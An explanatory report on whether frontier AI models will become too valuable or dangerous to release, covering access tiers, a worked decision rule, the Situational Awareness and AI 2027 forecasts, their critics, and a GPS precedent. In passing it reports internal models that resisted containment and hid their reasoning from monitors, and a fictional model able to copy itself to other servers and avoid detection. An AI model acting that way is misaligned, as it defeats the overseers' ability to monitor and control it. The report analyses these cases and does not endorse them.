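# Whether AI capabilities will become too valuable to release publicly

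## What withholding a model means, and when it would pay

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given time. So far they have mostly put these models on sale. According to Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are usually tested and refined inside the company for some months, then released publicly. People disagree about whether this will last as the models become more valuable to businesses and armed forces.

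Some people expect that a large enough leap in capability will lead governments or developers to keep the new model from the public. Others expect models to stay public, because most of the value comes from having many users and because rivals soon catch up.

Both sides can cite events from 2026. On 30 September Google said that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report a debate within both companies about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only in-house. Tarah Wheeler, chief security officer of the consultancy TPO Group, expects the opposite. In *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No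 Matter What* she calls it "myopic in the extreme" to think that no competitor will match Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models at the time. She adds that other companies probably already have such capabilities and are holding on to them, which complicates her case because a rival can catch up without releasing anything to the public.

Releasing a model here means letting the general public use it, either as a service or by downloading its weights. Withholding means keeping a working model, or a result it produced, from the public, whether the developer or the state makes that choice. A developer can publish a result and still withhold the model that produced it. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

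### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways of releasing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Five degrees of access are enough for discussing withholding, and they differ most in who can still take access away.

When a model is kept for internal use, only the developer's staff run it. In the most extreme case, Solaiman notes, only a small group within the company knows the model exists. The developer can switch the model off at any time.

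Solaiman's scale has no step for government-only access, where a state agency may use the model but the public may not. A developer that runs the model for the agency can revoke this access, within the limits of its contract and the law, but once the agency has a copy of the weights on its own computers, only the agency can end its use of the model.

Vetted access means use by customers whom the developer or the government has approved. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) suggests that bodies other than the developer could make these decisions, or that governments could regulate them. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. Either the developer or the government can then refuse access. Vetted access works well only while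 the model stays on the developer's servers. Solaiman points out that if approved customers receive the weights themselves, the developer cannot fully monitor whether they pass them on.

Hosted access lets the general public use a model while it stays on the developer's machines. This counts as release, but the developer can reverse it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a host can still monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a customer, and retire the model. A government can also restrict hosted access, as the United States did when it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in 2026. But a host cannot recall output it has already delivered. A competitor can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them to copy the original's abilities, a practice known as distillation.

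Once anyone can download a model's weights, nobody can revoke access to the downloaded copies, and the host loses all its other powers over them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting spread of risk as international and irreversible. The developer may not even control when the weights become public. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

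A developer can also move along this scale over time. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four successively larger sizes over nine months. A developer can reverse any step short of releasing the weights openly.

### Shared and exclusive value

Whether a developer gains by moving towards the public end depends on the kind of value the model has. Shared value remains or grows when many people use a capability. Faster programming is a civilian example. A hospital that gets its software written in half the time is no worse off when a bank does the same, and the model's developer earns money from both.

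A capability has exclusive value only while rivals lack it. In a document on international security, OpenAI gives a military example in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Missile submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them, so the first navy able to find them would have an enormous advantage until the other side could do the same. OpenAI raises the case out of concern for strategic stability, but the example also shows why a government might not want such a capability on general sale.

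The same model is usually valuable both to sell and to withhold. The skill that speeds up programming also finds flaws in other people's software, and a way into an enemy's network is worth most when only one party knows about it. A developer that hosts the model can try to sell the programming help and refuse requests to break into networks, but if it releases the weights, users can remove those refusals.

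### Valuable, dangerous or too costly

"Too powerful to release" can mean that a capability is valuable to whoever has exclusive access to it, that it is dangerous for others, or for anyone, to have, or that it costs too much to serve.

The argument from value is easiest to see in AI research. Acharya and Delaney argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that a company whose model speeds up its own engineers has little reason to give competitors the same tool. They cited Google's internal coding assistant, which was trained on the company's proprietary data. It is a mild example, because Google was selling other Gemini models to the public and had an ordinary reason to keep its code private. The incentive they describe should grow as models do more of the research, though selling such a capability dilutes it.

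A model may be dangerous because outsiders misuse it or because it acts in ways its own developer cannot control. Keeping it from the public helps against misuse but does much less about loss of control, since the model still runs inside the company. Mills's sources were worried mainly about control. They described internal models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests and that hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. It argues that otherwise the most capable systems advance where the people who might notice a problem cannot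 see them.

Mills's sources also bear on the argument from value. Employees told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which assumes that the profits come from releasing the models. These are anonymous accounts from people with strong views, but if companies already earned more by keeping models to themselves than by selling them, employees would probably complain that executives were withholding models for profit.

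For misuse, who gets a model first may matter more than how powerful it is. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) sets up a game between an attacker and a defender. When both have the same AI model, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changes the defender's welfare, from −13.79 to −13.22. The defender gains when it has the newer model and the attacker is one generation behind. These results come from a calibrated game, not from counts of real attacks, but they give developers a reason to withhold a model from the public and share it with defenders that they would not have if they were guarding a commercial advantage.

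Cost gets the least attention. Solaiman observes that ordinary hardware cannot run the largest models, so many people could not use the weights even if they had them. A company that hosts such a model must supply the hardware for every customer. A model that is worth running in-house on a few research problems might therefore lose money at any price the public would pay.

When a developer lifts a restriction on a model, the timing is a clue to why it imposed the restriction. If the model was too expensive to run, the developer should release it once computing gets cheaper. If the worry was misuse, release should follow once safeguards hold or defenders have fixed the weaknesses the model can exploit. A developer protecting a competitive advantage has no reason to wait for either, and should release the model when a rival catches up. The clue is imperfect because a developer worried about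 misuse may also release its model after a rival does, since withholding it then prevents less harm.

### A decision rule

The following rule is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. In it, a developer has a working model and a lead of T months, which is how long a rival would take to reach an equivalent capability independently. Exclusive use of the model is worth e a month. Releasing it brings in r a month but lets rivals learn from it, which shortens the lead to T′ months. Release also causes harm of d a month. Keeping the model secret has a fixed cost of F.

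Over the period of the lead, withholding yields eT − F and release yields eT′ + rT − dT. Withholding therefore pays when

**e(T − T′) + dT > rT + F**

The left side is the advantage that release would destroy plus the harm it would do. The right side is the benefit given up by withholding plus the cost of secrecy. That cost can be high. Acharya and Delaney judge in AI Frontiers that protection against the most capable state attackers would be prohibitively expensive for any single company. The four cases below use e = 10, r = 4 and F = 20.

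| Case | T | T′ | d | Left side | Right side | Does withholding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead | 6 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 44 | Yes |
| Short lead | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 32 | No |
| Long lead, rivals shut out of the released service | 6 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 44 | No |
| Short lead, harmful release | 3 | 0 | 3 | 39 | 32 | Yes |

Halving the lead would make release more profitable than withholding. If release does no harm and ends the advantage immediately, withholding is more profitable only when the lead is longer than F/(e − r), which here is three and a third months. Even a very valuable model is therefore worth more released if its lead is short.

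Forecasts of withholding tend to leave out the third case. The developer's lead is as long as in the first, but it has found a way to sell the model without helping its competitors as much, so it gives up two months of advantage instead of six. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that release helps rivals in two ways, by automating their research and through distillation, and reports that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. If such blocks work, T′ rises towards T and the case for secrecy weakens. But they can only work on a hosted service, and releasing open weights leaves T′ close to zero.

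In the last case, the developer's lead is too short to justify withholding the model for competitive advantage, and the harm of release is the deciding reason. So we can't tell much about why a developer withheld a model unless we also know how far behind its rivals were.

The rule is crude because it treats the monthly amounts as constant and the lead as known in advance. It also assumes that the rival will release its model once it catches up, which Wheeler's remark gives reason to doubt. Finally, it uses the same lead for everyone, whereas Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives attackers and defenders different waiting times.

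### What pays for a company and what pays for a state

Most measured leads in AI are short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that models have held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026, so a delay meant to prevent misuse may not work for much longer than that before a similar model is free to download. GPT-4 kept its lead for a year while on sale, which suggests that a developer can release a model without losing its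 advantage.

These figures compare only models that outsiders could test, so the gap between the companies' unreleased models may be larger or smaller. A lead on a general index also does not guarantee a lead in a specific skill, such as breaking into networks.

Even so, the invented values above show why a company and a state could reach different answers about the same model. A company's nearest rival is another company. With a lead of seven weeks, withholding is worth about 16 and selling 26, so the company should sell. The United States as a whole compares itself with China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. With a seven-month lead, withholding is worth 70 and selling 48, so the state should withhold. But it gets those seven months only if it restrains all its own developers, since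 otherwise the next American company releases an equivalent within weeks.

The monthly amounts also differ between a company and a state. A company counts its profit and whatever share of the harm falls on it through lawsuits or lost reputation, while a state ought to count all of the harm. A state can also use a military advantage that a company could only sell. But a state also gives up more by withholding a model, because it loses what every user would have gained beyond the price they paid, and perhaps some influence abroad. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries which fear losing access to American models may turn to Chinese ones. If the benefit of release to the state is 8 a month instead of 4, the seven-month sum becomes 70 against 76, and release is again the better choice.

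Much of the dispute about governments therefore depends on how the military value of keeping a model exclusive compares with the civilian value of sharing it, and nobody has measured either. Secrecy may also hide the work from a state's own legislators but not from its rivals. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A state in that position gives up the benefits of release while its lead runs out.

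## The forecast that governments will take over, and its critics

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays predicting that some form of American government project would be developing the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. Alongside it he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people can. OpenAI had fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he lost the job for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as leaking.

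*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published ten months later, is a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive, centred on a fictional American company. Both works are mainly about who will control powerful AI. That is a separate question from whether it will be released, because a government could control a model and still let the public use it.

### From military advantage to a government project

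Aschenbrenner's case in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, begins with military power. He expects superintelligence to change warfare so quickly that the American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. A lead of months could then decide a war. If he is right, exclusive control of such a system would be worth far more to a state than any revenue the system could earn.

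He argues that no government would leave superintelligence to a start-up, because a chief executive with sole command of it would hold something comparable to a private nuclear arsenal and might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, constitutions and military chains of command have restrained armed power for centuries, while the special boards that AI companies set up to govern themselves have no such record.

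Aschenbrenner also doubts that any private company could withstand an all-out Chinese effort to steal its model weights or research methods. A spy who copies the weights has the finished system, and one who learns the methods can help a rival train its own. Protection would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material and physical security at the data centres, and only a government can supply some of these. He thinks the threat of theft is almost enough by itself to make a government project necessary. He adds that competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety tests, since each would fear that the others would carry on.

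So he expects development to move into what he calls The Project, which would be closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to literal nationalization. It might be a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers, with the companies agreeing more or less voluntarily to merge.

He gave dates for most of this. "Shocking" advances would come in 2025 or 2026, and AI would bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. The mood in Washington would darken around 2026 or 2027, possibly after an AI hacked critical systems by itself. Between late 2026 and 2028, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. AI systems would be rapidly improving AI by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would follow by 2030. He concedes that governments start late. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the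 atomic bomb in 1939, for example, but the full-scale American effort began only in December 1941.

*Situational Awareness* predicts that AI capabilities will be withheld from the public only temporarily, but gives no date for when this would end. The government would keep military uses, but once the international situation had settled, companies would develop civilian products, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Open-weight models would also continue, a couple of years behind the frontier.

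He argues least for the step from government control to withholding. A government could guard the weights and still let the public use the models through a hosted service, since customers never hold the weights. He says only that in the first, dangerous period the task will not be "to build cool products". To justify closing the service, he would need to show that customers would misuse it, that rivals would copy the models by distillation, or that serving the public would use up computing power the Project needed.

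### Which models the company in AI 2027 keeps

*AI 2027* gives some of those reasons. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors and trains its models mainly to speed up its own AI research. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a multiplier, where 3 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

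| Model | When it appears | Research multiplier | What OpenBrain does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 in early 2026 | Uses it in-house, then releases it in early 2026 |
| Agent-1-mini | Late 2026 | Not given | Releases it at a tenth of the cost of Agent-1 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Keeps it and shows it to officials |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, then 10 by June | Keeps it; close allies get limited access in August |
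| Agent-3-mini | July 2027 | Not given | Releases it at a tenth of the cost of Agent-3 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | Keeps it |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Not given | Keeps it, then admits senior officials; in one of two endings the public gets it in 2028 |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain changes its policy with Agent-2 and holds the model back. Tests show that Agent-2 might be able to break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, and the company says it is acting responsibly. AI 2027 puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks and adds that OpenBrain really wants to concentrate on its own research. A note to an earlier passage explains the irony. Safety researchers worry about models that can do AI research mainly because of what happens when a company uses them internally, but OpenBrain uses that worry to justify telling the public less. The company makes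 the decision, and it cites danger when its motive is to keep the model's value for itself.

In AI 2027, secrecy keeps out safety evaluators but not spies. A few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do, and so do Chinese spies, who steal its weights in February. Britain's AI Security Institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but it learns nothing of the next model because OpenBrain applies the agreement only to external deployment.

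By July 2027 the trailing American companies are selling models close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but far better than anything its competitors sell, and keeps the full Agent-3 for itself. The decision rule given earlier treated release as a choice about one model. A company that also has a cheaper, weaker model can earn income by releasing that one, and it gives away only part of its advantage because competitors can't learn from the stronger model.

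A model that takes less computing power to run also leaves more for research. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, says that AI companies probably wouldn't release many new models during very rapid progress, because they would rather use the resources to go faster. In this case, the wish to save resources is hard to separate from the value of keeping a model exclusive, because the main thing a company gives up by serving customers is research it could have done instead.

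In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini despite evidence that it could be dangerous. An outside evaluator gives the model extra training on biological weapons data and finds that it can then guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. OpenBrain still releases it, on its own servers, where the model reliably refuses such requests. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real companies, but it does show how AI 2027 predicts they will behave. OpenBrain withholds a model when the danger suits its plans, but responds to a worse danger with better safeguards when withholding would get in the way of sales.

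The government steps in after OpenBrain has already begun withholding its best model from the public. In February 2027 the President considers options that go as far as full nationalization. His advisers warn that this could ruin a productive company, and he settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract. Security clearances for staff follow in May. In October, after a leak about Agent-4's behaviour, officials join company leaders on an oversight committee, which in one ending votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 internally. The White House also draws up a plan to give OpenBrain other companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. *Introducing AI 2027* describes the result as closer to defence contracting than to full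 nationalization. Aschenbrenner expected roughly the same arrangement.

In the story, OpenBrain leads China by only two months in August 2027. That lead matters because OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 by then, so two months of its work equals about fifty months of progress on algorithms at the old pace. If the multiplier were close to 1, the lead would be worth only about two months of progress, and most of the case for secrecy would disappear.

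### Deterrence instead of a monopoly

Some people who accept the military premise still reject a government project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology and calls superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company with defence contracts.

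Hendrycks and his co-authors are answering the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the most extreme form of that idea, a single project under direct government control, and suggests that the Defense Production Act might supply the legal power. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such a project would provoke an attack. They argue that satellites could see the compound, and that China would not stand by while the United States finished a system that could dominate China or might escape everyone's control. A rival could corrupt the training remotely or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

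If they are right, a state can't easily gain the exclusive value Aschenbrenner has in mind, because trying to do so invites sabotage before the system is ready. That removes one reason for withholding, but the paper gives another, which is to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states. It proposes that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. If it helps attackers more but the harm would stay local, the paper leaves the question open.

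The paper puts biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure in the restricted group, which would be restricted because of the danger they pose. The problem with software is the delay before fixes reach the machines that run it. Chrome's developers can fix a flaw quickly, but a water plant may run old software for years because it can't be shut down or the supplier has gone out of business.

The deterrence argument depends on sabotage working. In *AI 2027*, the President orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project after the theft of Agent-2, but they do little damage because China has disconnected its main computing site from outside networks. Missile strikes would be more likely to work but could start a war. Neither cyberattacks nor missiles would help much once a finished model has been copied elsewhere.

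### Control without ownership

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) divides state control into several powers, whereas much of the argument over nationalization treats it as all or nothing. Three of these powers matter most for release. Custody is physical control of the weights and the machines that hold them. Release authority is the power to decide whether and when a model goes public. Access rules determine which customers may use a model and for what purposes.

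A government can take one kind of control over AI without the others. In the AI 2027 scenario, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, which gives the state partial custody of the models, but the company still decides to release Agent-3-mini. In 2026, by contrast, the actual US government restricted access to two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to stagger a release, without owning either company or holding their models' weights.

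The Cairo Review predicts that American control will grow in stages. The first is mandatory reporting, which began in 2023 when President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety test results. The government would then set conditions, such as restricting access to approved users or limiting the publication of weights. After that, it might have classified versions of models and priority access to chips and electricity. Outright seizure would be a last resort after a crisis, because it would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

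Governments can gain more control over AI without reducing public access to it. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful uses. The dispute was about military and intelligence uses of the model, so the government could have won it completely while Claude stayed on sale to the public.

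China has stronger powers to compel companies but, in the Review's view, less need to take them over. Officials can already steer them through model registration, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. A takeover might also drive away the engineers who make the companies valuable.

### The nuclear comparison

Aschenbrenner puts AGI in a category "more like nukes than the internet". Maxwell Tabarrok replied the following month that this is the wrong category. He accepts Aschenbrenner's other claims, including that investment will be huge, that AGI will arrive and that it will be important in war, but denies that a government takeover follows from them.

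His counterexample is electricity. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on it, but private companies produce most of it and the government is one customer among many. The same goes for steel, explosives and computing. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a country that has both still can't build one without the right engineers and blueprints. Armed forces therefore keep the last few steps of production secret and leave the earlier ones open. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees nearly every step of their production.

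Tabarrok thinks governments may or may not take over AI, depending on how much a military has to add to a general model to make it useful in war. If the model needs special tools and classified information, the military can keep those secret and buy the same model as everyone else. He disputes the premise that a state must control an entire industry to protect its military uses.

The best answer to Tabarrok is that a model's weights may contain most of a military capability, while a power station doesn't contain the design of a bomber. If a model can find its own way into an enemy's network, there is little left to do in a secret final step. Mythos, the Anthropic model that can do some cybersecurity tasks better than people, makes this more than hypothetical. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.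 But those reports also support Tabarrok's argument, since the agency was using a private company's model without having taken over the company.

His account seems easier to defend for submarines or aircraft, where using a model's advice still requires factories and classified test data. The nuclear comparison may fit hacking but little else, and a government that agreed would try to restrict a model's hacking ability and leave the rest of the model on sale.

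Aschenbrenner could also point to the cost of frontier AI. He expects it to need computing clusters worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so only two or three organisations could compete. Governments could control these clusters as they control uranium enrichment, which is difficult and requires large plants. This would make a takeover easier to carry out, but it doesn't show that one is worthwhile.

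The nuclear comparison also weakens his account of how civilian use returns. Governments could allow nuclear power while keeping the bomb to themselves because ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough for a weapon. With AI, a hospital and an attacker may be able to use the same weights.

### Commercial and political barriers

A week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Anton Leicht questioned in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* whether governments would want to take over. Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about a technology from civilians and companies to the security services.

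Leicht argued on commercial grounds that the state already gets most of what it wants from the current arrangement. Companies improve their models because customers pay for them, and investors fund the work in the hope of future profits. The atomic bomb had no such market, so it might not have been built without government money and direction. If the government took over frontier AI, investors could no longer count on a return and competition between the companies would weaken. Leicht also thought that the military value of ordinary progress in AI was small compared with its economic value, because armed forces need far more reliability than offices do.

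A government takeover would mean heavy public spending and interference with private business, and the technology investors in President Trump's coalition opposed both. Leicht notes that when Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks, although he could easily have claimed a military success.

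Leicht also suspects the forecasters' motives. Established developers gain protection from new competitors if they become defence suppliers, contractors gain business, and safety advocates may find that Republicans will accept rules for a strategic weapon that they would reject for a consumer product. If enough of these people call government control inevitable, others start preparing for it, which helps bring it about. These incentives don't make the forecasts false, but they are a reason to check them carefully.

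Leicht disputes the premise that a state which sees AI as important will find control worthwhile. He concedes that an external shock could easily outweigh his barriers, and Aschenbrenner's forecast assumes such a shock. The events of 2026 strengthen a second reply, which is that Leicht's barriers apply to expensive kinds of control. Buying a company or paying for its data centres takes a lot of public money, but an order to delay a model costs the Treasury almost nothing, and the developer and its customers bear the loss. His argument therefore works much better against nationalization than against government power over release.

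### Power through spread across the economy

The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe go further and question whether having a technology first makes a state powerful. They study general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which are used in almost every industry. They argue that these technologies change armed forces broadly and slowly, often by making the wider economy more productive, and that militaries able to draw on a strong civilian industry gain the most.

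The most direct challenge to the case for withholding is that a state becomes strong by letting its companies, engineers and hospitals use the technology. A government that locked frontier AI in a secure compound would therefore be holding back the source of its own strength. On this view, the value of sharing AI and the value of keeping it exclusive do not compete over the long run. China's policy appears to rest on a similar idea. The Cairo Review describes a programme called "AI Plus", which promotes AI across industry, public services and science instead of confining it to a weapons complex.

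A defender of the takeover forecast would say that electricity spread slowly because people had to redesign factories around it and train workers to use it. In AI 2027, the decisive work happens inside data centres, where AI systems improve other AI systems before the outside economy has time to change. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. If that is possible, AI would spread through the economy too late to affect the outcome.

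The AI 2027 scenario itself gives a reason to doubt its forecast. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed, yet algorithmic progress only quadruples because experiments and other bottlenecks slow it down. AI 2027 predicts that later models will overcome such limits. If they don't, Ding and Dafoe's slower history is the better guide.

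Even if the slower account is right, a state could have good reason to keep a particular result secret, such as a way into an enemy's network. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the two views. They recommend that states adopt AI widely to stay competitive while keeping capabilities that could cause mass harm away from terrorists.

### The missing open-weight models

Another objection, which is mostly correct, is that AI 2027 leaves out open-weight models. In the scenario's early 2026, an open-weight model is among the competitors that match OpenBrain's older public model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Open-weight models play no part in the story after that, even though they helped prompt the release.

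The omission matters most for Agent-3-mini. American officials in the story fear that terrorists with its weights could destroy civilization, and the public is safe only because the model stays on OpenBrain's servers. If open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months, the average lag Epoch AI found, anyone could download a comparable model by about November 2027. The objection is therefore to the assumption that the leading company, or the government behind it, can decide when the public gets a capability.

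In a passage on the "(ir)relevance" of open-source AI, *My Takeaways From AI 2027* puts the scenario's leading companies a year or two ahead. That lead looks too long given a measured lag of four months, but the lag could grow under the conditions the scenario describes. Developers of open models can learn by distillation from closed models that are sold publicly, but not from Agent-2 or Agent-3, which OpenBrain never releases. Even a four-month lead would cover years of ordinary research at OpenBrain's speed. Aschenbrenner adds that open developers may be unable to afford the largest clusters.

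These replies have some merit, but they apply only to the most advanced internal models. Once a company sells a model to the public, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini, others can start copying it.

### The forecasts by late 2026

Most of these critics grant that AI will advance quickly, but Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, argues that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If AGI came decades later, a government takeover might too, but the delay wouldn't settle what a government would do once AGI arrived. AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, has moved its own dates in both directions. It says that 2027 was its single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, though its median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 it made its median date for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers a year and a half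 later. In early 2026 it reported that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months.

By late 2026 the forecasts had been more accurate about the technology than about who would control it. Aschenbrenner was right that a model's hacking ability would bring the security services in, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits him with foreseeing that American data centres would turn to natural gas. But he had thought it absurd to build an AI Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, where developers were by then building a site with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The American companies had not merged, and no government project had replaced them, though Aschenbrenner's window for the Project runs to 2028, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong. Officials had intervened over particular models, but at least one intervention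 was short, since the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* records that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for the public on 9 July. AI 2027 placed both the withholding of models and government concern in early 2027, which was too late. Anthropic was already keeping Mythos from the public in the first half of 2026. It was more open about this than AI 2027's OpenBrain. It announced the model, cited misuse as the reason for withholding it, and gave access to selected companies that maintain critical software.

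## GPS, a military signal first degraded and then opened to civilians

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a network of American satellites that lets a receiver determine its position and the time. The Defense Department began the programme in 1973 for its own forces. During the 1990s it deliberately made the public signal less accurate, and it stopped doing this in May 2000. GPS is a useful precedent because for ten years the government gave the public a weakened version of a valuable military technology instead of keeping it secret or releasing it in full.

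### Two services from the same satellites

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts its position and the exact time. Radio waves travel at a known speed, so a receiver can use the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. A receiver needs four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, altitude and the error in its own clock (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019, *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*). If a satellite's clock is wrong by just a tenth of a millionth of a second, the calculated distance is wrong by 30 metres.

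GPS satellites provide two services. The Precise Positioning Service is for the American armed forces, federal agencies and selected allies. It uses an encrypted code, the Y-code, which only receivers with authorised decryption can read, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). The Standard Positioning Service is free to anyone with a receiver.

The government widened the gap between the military and civilian signals with Selective Availability, a feature that added error to the civilian signal. The *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, which officials drew up in 2000, describe how the satellites slightly shifted their clock signals and broadcast altered data about their orbits. Both methods made a receiver miscalculate its distance from each satellite. The alterations followed a code, so authorised receivers could remove them.

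Everyone else got a horizontal position that was accurate to within about 100 metres 95% of the time. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) describes the calculated position moving in random directions, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly. The error changed in a way that kept users from measuring it once and subtracting it, or from quickly averaging it out. The signal was still accurate enough for a ship in open water, but a car's navigation system could place the driver a block or two from the right street, and an enemy could not use the signal to aim at a particular building.

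The Air Force could set the error at any level, including zero. It turned Selective Availability on in March 1990, set it to zero that September for the war against Iraq, and restored it in July 1991. The usual explanation is that American troops were short of military receivers and carried civilian ones. If so, the error would have made GPS less accurate for American troops in the first war in which they used it.

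### The promises of 1983 and 1996

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. About two weeks later the White House (1983) announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once the system was operational, which it expected in 1988. A deputy press secretary, reading the statement to reporters, promised three-dimensional positions but did not say how accurate they would be.

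Civilians were already using GPS before the 1983 offer. In 1981 three federal agencies jointly commissioned a receiver for surveyors from Texas Instruments, and in 1982 a federal committee tested another, the Macrometer. The offer added a promise that airlines and other governments could hold Washington to, and later administrations repeated it to the international bodies for aviation and shipping. The system became fully operational in 1995, later than planned.

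In March 1996, the Clinton White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) declared an intention to stop degrading the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability, within a decade, with a yearly review from 2000. It also told the Defense Department to find ways of preventing hostile use of GPS that did not unduly disrupt civilian use. The armed forces therefore had up to ten years to replace the restriction with something narrower. Manufacturers welcomed the certainty, and FlightGlobal quoted their trade council as saying that foreign customers could now invest with confidence.

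### Why the restriction lost its worth

Users who stayed near a fixed station could get around the degraded signal most easily. In differential GPS, an operator places a receiver at an exactly known position. The receiver compares that position with the one it calculates from the satellite signals, and the station broadcasts a correction that nearby receivers can apply. Because those receivers have almost the same error, the correction removes most of it. The talking points put the resulting accuracy at 1 to 7 metres, which was better than the basic civilian signal would offer even without Selective Availability.

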